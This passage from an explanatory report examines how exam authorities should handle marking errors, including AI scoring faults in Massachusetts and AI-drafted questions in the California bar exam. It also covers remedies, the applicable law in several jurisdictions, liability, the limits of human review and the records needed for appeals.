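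Next, the authority has to find out who is affected. If the answer key was wrong, a computer can list them in minutes. A marking fault takes longer because the authority has to find the cause and then every answer it could have affected, including those of candidates who never complained. People should also re-mark a random sample of the answers that seem unaffected. If they find no errors in 500, the true error rate is probably below 0.6% (about 3/500), but among a million answers there could still be up to 6,000 wrong marks.

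The authority can choose a remedy only after that. It can correct the key, accept more than one answer, drop the question, have people mark the answers again, or hold a new exam. Someone who did not run the original calculation should repeat the new one. The authority then reissues the results, tells each candidate whose mark has changed, and sends the corrected list to universities the same day.

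A new exam is the last resort, because it needs a second secret paper of equal difficulty and puts the results of candidates who did well at risk, but sometimes it is unavoidable. Washington state had to scrap its first sitting of the NextGen bar exam, a new test from the NCBE. Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reports that the NCBE gave $50,000 to a fund set up by the state's bar association for affected candidates.

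### One wrong key among a million candidates

Suppose the answer key for the 4-mark question about the ball's acceleration wrongly lists A instead of B. A million candidates answer it as the pretest students did, so 620,000 choose B, 250,000 choose A and 130,000 choose C or D. The authority finds the mistake after publishing the results. As in the earlier example, about 4,000 candidates share each total mark near the middle.

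The table shows roughly how far a candidate near the middle would move in the ranking, assuming that candidates at every nearby total score gave the same mix of answers.

| Remedy | Chose B (right) | Chose A (recorded key) | Chose C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | Up 10,100 | Down 21,900 | Down 5,900 |
| Accept both A and B | Up 6,100 | Down 9,900 | Down 9,900 |
| Drop the question | Up 4,000 | Down 12,000 | Up 4,000 |

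Correcting the key gives 4 marks to a candidate who chose B and takes 4 from those who chose A, so the candidate overtakes everyone who chose A and was up to 8 marks ahead. That is 8 × 4,000 × 0.25 = 8,000 people. Those who chose C or D keep their marks, so the candidate overtakes only those who were up to 4 marks ahead, which is 4 × 4,000 × 0.13 = 2,080 people.

Correcting the key is the only remedy here that gives every candidate the rank their answers deserve. Accepting both answers lowers nobody's mark, but candidates who got the physics wrong keep 4 marks, and everyone else near the middle ends up about 4,000 places lower than they should be. Accepting both suits a question that has two right answers.

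Dropping the question or giving everyone the 4 marks leaves candidates who chose B about 6,100 places too low, because they lose their advantage for knowing the answer. Either remedy makes sense for a question with no right answer.

The choice looks different in a licensing exam with a fixed pass mark. If the pass mark is near the middle, correcting the key turns about 9,900 fails into passes and 4,000 passes into fails. Accepting both answers passes the same 9,900 and takes no passes away, but it licenses 4,000 people who fell short of the standard.

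### Repairing lost places

Suppose the same exam fills 500,000 university places. Correcting the key raises the average total, so the cut score rises by about 1.5 marks. About 6,250 candidates gain a place and the same number lose one. Some 770 of those who lose a place chose C or D, and their marks do not change.

Before universities make offers, correcting the results produces the right allocation. Afterwards, taking back a place harms someone who did nothing wrong and may have turned down another course. The authority could let everyone keep their place and add 6,250 more, an increase of 1.25%. That total is manageable, but the extra candidates want places on particular courses. The authority would have to rerun the whole allocation to find out which course each candidate would have got into, and that course may have no room until the following year.

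England faced a much larger version of this problem in 2020, when the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual designed a statistical model, not a language model, to set grades for A levels, the exams that decide most university places. The model used each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their students. About 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had recommended. Students received their grades on 13 August. After protests, the authorities decided on 17 August to give each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

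Universities had already filled many places, so the government lifted its limits on student numbers, and some students had to wait a year. The share of A and A* grades also rose from about a quarter to well over a third, making these students harder to compare with those of other years. The model kept national results stable, as its designers intended, so there was no faulty key to correct. But it did little to protect able students at schools with weak past results.

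### How a teacher found the Massachusetts error

In 2025, AI marking gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's school tests. A teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A district official reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and the official thought it deserved six.

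Lowell reported the problem in mid-July, when the state lets districts check preliminary results. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and staff rechecked the score distributions of randomly chosen batches. The state says it resolved the problem in early August, before families normally receive full reports. The stakes for students were also lower because voters had ended the test's role as a graduation requirement in November 2024.

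The state gave no cause beyond a temporary technical issue. Its engine learns from essays that people have scored, so the case is better evidence about how a marking system can fail than about a chatbot's judgement. The scale of the harm is also slightly unclear, because the state reported an average of one or two affected students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be almost ten per district.

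People were already checking some of the machine's scores. According to DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), the state education department's account of the scoring, people also score 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8 and every essay in grade 10. A random tenth of the 1,400 affected essays would be about 140. Either the checks missed the affected batches, or people did read some of these essays and nobody followed up the gaps between the human and machine scores. Errors in 0.2% of essays would hardly change the average agreement between the two, so an authority should investigate every very large gap as well as monitor the average.

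A contractor scored thousands of Mississippi state tests incorrectly, in a case not known to involve AI. State staff noticed that results had dipped but could not confirm an error. Many districts knew at once that something was wrong because they could look at individual students, according to Our Tupelo's *Vendor scored thousands of state tests incorrectly, MDE finds*.

This kind of check needs someone who knows the student and can see both the answer and its mark. Gaokao candidates receive totals, and their teachers don't see the marked scripts. A province that used machine marks could let schools inspect a sample of them before it finalised results. The sample would have to be small, because results come out less than three weeks after the first paper.

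### What followed in California

California's main remedies after the February 2025 bar exam dealt with the software failures. The State Bar's only remedy for faulty AI-drafted questions was to drop some of them from the scoring.

*AI, technological cashouts and exam reform* (Joyce and Manoukian, 2025) describes how the Supreme Court agreed to lower the raw pass mark from 560 to 534. The State Bar also estimated scores for missing answers from the candidate's other answers and the question's difficulty. According to the California State Auditor, these two steps raised the pass rate from an estimated 36% to about 58%. Two later changes raised it to 65.3%. Where graders had read a written answer twice, counting the higher score instead of the average let another 227 people pass. Replacing low marks on a practical task with candidates' essay marks added 80 more.

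Lowering the pass mark also helped candidates whose software had worked, presumably because nobody could measure how much software problems had affected each person. This is a drawback in a licensing exam, where the pass mark is meant to protect clients.

Only 78 people took a make-up exam, which was open to those who had been unable to start or had submitted too few answers. The State Bar waived nearly 3,000 people's fees for a later exam. Those who had failed or withdrawn could also apply for a provisional licence under a programme due to end in December 2027.

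Two settlements followed, both over the exam platform, not the AI-drafted questions. In July 2026, Meazure Learning agreed to pay the State Bar of California $5.25 million and waive an unpaid invoice of $1.36 million. The State Bar had sued for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, alleging that the company had oversold its ability to deliver a largely remote exam (California Courts Newsroom's *Calif. State Bar Settles Suit Against Exam Vendor for $5.25M* (2026)). Meazure admitted no liability.

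The company has also agreed to pay $1.35 million to settle a class action by test-takers and to run quality checks before future bar exams, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*. The two sides have asked a federal court for preliminary approval. The settlement would come to about $320 each before legal fees if it were split equally among all 4,231 people who sat the exam.

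The legislature responded to the AI-drafted questions with an October 2025 law that requires the Committee of Bar Examiners to disclose any use of AI to write questions for the bar exam or grade it. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 253* (2025) wrongly describes this as a ban. The law also requires 18 months' notice of a new supplier of multiple-choice questions and two years' notice of a remote exam. Either requirement would have prevented the rush of 2024.

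The governor signed a second law in August 2026, and it takes effect in 2028. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1651* (2026), requires the State Bar to disclose AI-generated content in questions, answer keys and scoring rubrics 60 days before an exam, even if a person has revised that content. But the law covers only material that the State Bar develops or explicitly orders. The State Bar had pointed out that it might not know how outside suppliers produced their material, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1651 (Dixon)* (2026).

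That exception could soon cover most of the exam. The State Bar has recommended that California adopt the NCBE's NextGen exam, which Washington had to scrap, in July 2028. If the Supreme Court agrees, the second law probably won't apply to the NCBE's questions. The first law has no such exception, but the committee can give notice only of what it knows about, so its contract should require the NCBE to disclose any use of AI.

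The State Bar's own rules are stricter than either law in one respect, because since November 2025 staff have needed the board's approval to use AI in drafting bar exam questions. The auditor has also asked the State Bar to define which changes staff must refer to more senior people, and to require managers to approve any work outside a supplier's contract. In August 2026, the policymaking body of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, backed measures urging more oversight of bar exams (Law360's *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures*).

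### European Union law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes several kinds of educational AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions or watch for cheating in exams. Their suppliers must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and must tell the people affected that the systems are being used.

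These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for education is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the first summer exams under the rules will be in 2028.

Marking essays clearly falls within the high-risk class. Drafting questions may not, since a drafting tool doesn't evaluate anyone. The Act also exempts some systems that only detect unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. Software like Chongqing's probably doesn't qualify for this exemption, because it tracks individual markers, and monitoring workers' performance is also on the high-risk list.

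Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with serious effects if a machine alone makes it. A country can authorise such decisions by law, but it must then provide safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a machine's mark could count as an automated decision if an official signs it off without reading the essay.

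The court had already ruled in 2017, in a trainee accountant's case from Ireland, that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. Candidates can therefore normally ask for a copy of both. A machine's marks and reasons are probably personal data too.

### Chinese law and the gaokao score review

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 contains a similar right. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's interests, Article 24 lets them demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by a machine alone. The law applies to state bodies, and it also requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal information for automated decisions.

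It is less clear whether the right covers exam marks. The law defines automated decision-making as the automatic analysis of matters such as a person's behaviour, interests, finances or health, followed by a decision. A candidate could argue that an essay is behaviour, but an authority could reply that marking assesses a piece of work. If people give every mark, as the provinces described earlier say, Article 24 is little help to candidates anyway.

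Secrecy is another obstacle. The law lets people see and copy their personal information unless other laws require confidentiality, and the gaokao's answers and scoring guides are state secrets. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they probably don't cover a marking model used only inside an exam centre.

In practice, a candidate's main remedy is the score review, which officials in Shanxi limit to clerical checks, such as whether the scan is complete and the marks add up. If a machine gave zero to an essay that deserved six out of seven, as happened in Lowell, the essay would pass every check and the zero would stand. A province that lets a machine's mark count should therefore also give candidates the right to have a person reread their answers.

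### England and the United States

England has a single exam regulator, Ofqual, which has a statutory duty to maintain standards and public confidence and can fine an exam board up to 10% of its turnover. Boards remain responsible for work they pass to contractors. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker, and candidates have the right to a marking review. The reviewer must correct marking errors but leave unchanged any mark that a marker could reasonably have given. That test is based on the assumption that the marker exercised judgement, so if a machine produced the mark, a fresh human mark would be a better starting point.

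The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made Britain's data law more permissive than the EU's by allowing more decisions by machine alone, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts what candidates write in exams from the general right of access to personal data, although exam boards let schools see marked GCSE and A-level scripts.

Candidates can ask a court to review whether a public body's decision was lawful. In a useful precedent from 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using facial recognition software without doing enough to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret. An exam authority could face the same criticism if it relied on a supplier's assurance that a marking model was fair.

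The United States has no national exam regulator. Federal law requires state school tests to be valid and reliable and forbids discrimination, but states run the tests and decide most remedies. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that Florida could not deny diplomas based on a test unless schools had taught the material. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston let teachers pursue a claim that their school district had violated due process by rating them with secret software, because they had no way to check their scores. Students who failed a graduation test marked by secret software could make a similar argument, though the Houston case settled before trial.

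Being able to check a result can matter more than any general right. In 2000 a contractor used wrong answer keys to mark a maths test that Minnesota students had to pass to graduate, and about 8,000 of them wrongly failed. The error was found after a father insisted on seeing his daughter's paper. The contractor later settled the students' claims for millions of dollars.

### Who answers for what

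| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Exam authority | Whether to use a model, the contracts, the checks and the published result | Every wrong result, to the candidate |
| Contractor | The marking or drafting system and its instructions | Faults in that system, and reporting them promptly, to the authority |
| Model provider | The underlying model and its updates | Unannounced changes, data leaks and false claims about the model |
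| Human reviewer | The questions or answers they actually read | Careless or dishonest review, if they had the time and power to do it properly |

The authority should answer to candidates for all errors, because it chose the other parties and candidates have no contract with them. It can then recover its costs, as the State Bar did from Meazure. Most appeals would be hopeless if candidates with wrong marks had to pursue a software company in another country.

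This arrangement is weak because an authority can recover only what its contracts allow. The State Bar's contract with ACS did not cover question writing, so it set no standard for the AI-drafted questions. Companies that sell general access to a chatbot usually limit their liability and do not promise that it can mark exams. Under the AI Act, an organisation that turns a general model into a high-risk system can become subject to the supplier's duties. An authority that writes its own marking prompt for a chatbot may therefore become legally responsible for documenting and testing the whole system.

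A named official should approve each use of a model. In California, nobody still working at the State Bar could say who had decided to have ACS write the questions, so it was almost impossible to hold any individual responsible.

### Does a human in the loop settle it?

Officials often answer concerns about AI by saying that a person remains "in the loop", but this justifies confidence only if that person is likely to notice an error and can correct it.

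The cases here give mixed support at best for relying on people to catch and correct errors. California's reviewers approved many questions that the State Bar later dropped. In Massachusetts, people scored a tenth of the younger pupils' essays, yet the state learned of the problem from a school. In 2020, Britain's data regulator reported that Ofqual said its model involved no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part. They did supply information and check results, but a teacher could not overrule the model when it lowered a student's grade.

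The Massachusetts error is limited evidence for human review, even though a person caught it. The Lowell teacher who noticed it was outside the official checks, knew the students and had a reason to doubt the scores. A reviewer who sees a plausible mark beside an anonymous essay, with hundreds more to read, has much less to go on.

An authority can test how well its reviewers catch the machine's errors by planting wrong marks among the real ones. Suppose it plants 100 and the reviewers correct 30. If the machine marks 2% of essays badly wrong and reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, 1.4% remain wrong, or about 10,000 essays in a province with 720,000 candidates. The authority can then test whether reviewers catch more errors when they mark each essay before seeing the machine's mark.

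Human review can also put the blame on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A marker who has ten seconds to review each essay would be in that position. Legal tests increasingly depend on what the reviewer actually does. The test in British law is whether human involvement was "meaningful", and European data regulators say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

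### The records an appeal needs

A person who reviews a contested result must be able to see what happened to that candidate's answer. For each answer, the authority should keep:

- the scanned image and any transcript that the model read
- the question, key and rubric in force at the time, with any later corrections
- the model's name, version and settings, and the exact instructions it received
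- the model's original output, including marks for each criterion and its reasons
- every human mark, with the time and whether the marker had seen the machine's mark
- any flag, adjustment or conversion between the first mark and the published result

It also needs the system's test results, daily checks and log of known faults, which can show whether a complaint is part of a wider problem. The model's stated reasons are the least reliable of these records, and a new mark from a person who hasn't seen the old one is better evidence.

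The authority should hold its own copy of all exam records from the start, because a candidate with an appeal deadline can't wait for the authority to reach a settlement with its contractor. The State Bar of California's *General Release and Settlement Agreement*, reached more than a year after the exam, requires its contractor, Meazure, to hand over exam responses, chats with invigilators, support requests and videos, and then delete them.

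The records must also be kept for as long as a result can be challenged. The AI Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a court case. The provider of an online model may also withdraw the version that marked the exam, and then nobody can rerun it. The authority should require the provider to keep that version available until the last appeal ends. The authority can withhold the prompt from candidates, who might pass it to tutoring firms, but show it to an independent reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential.
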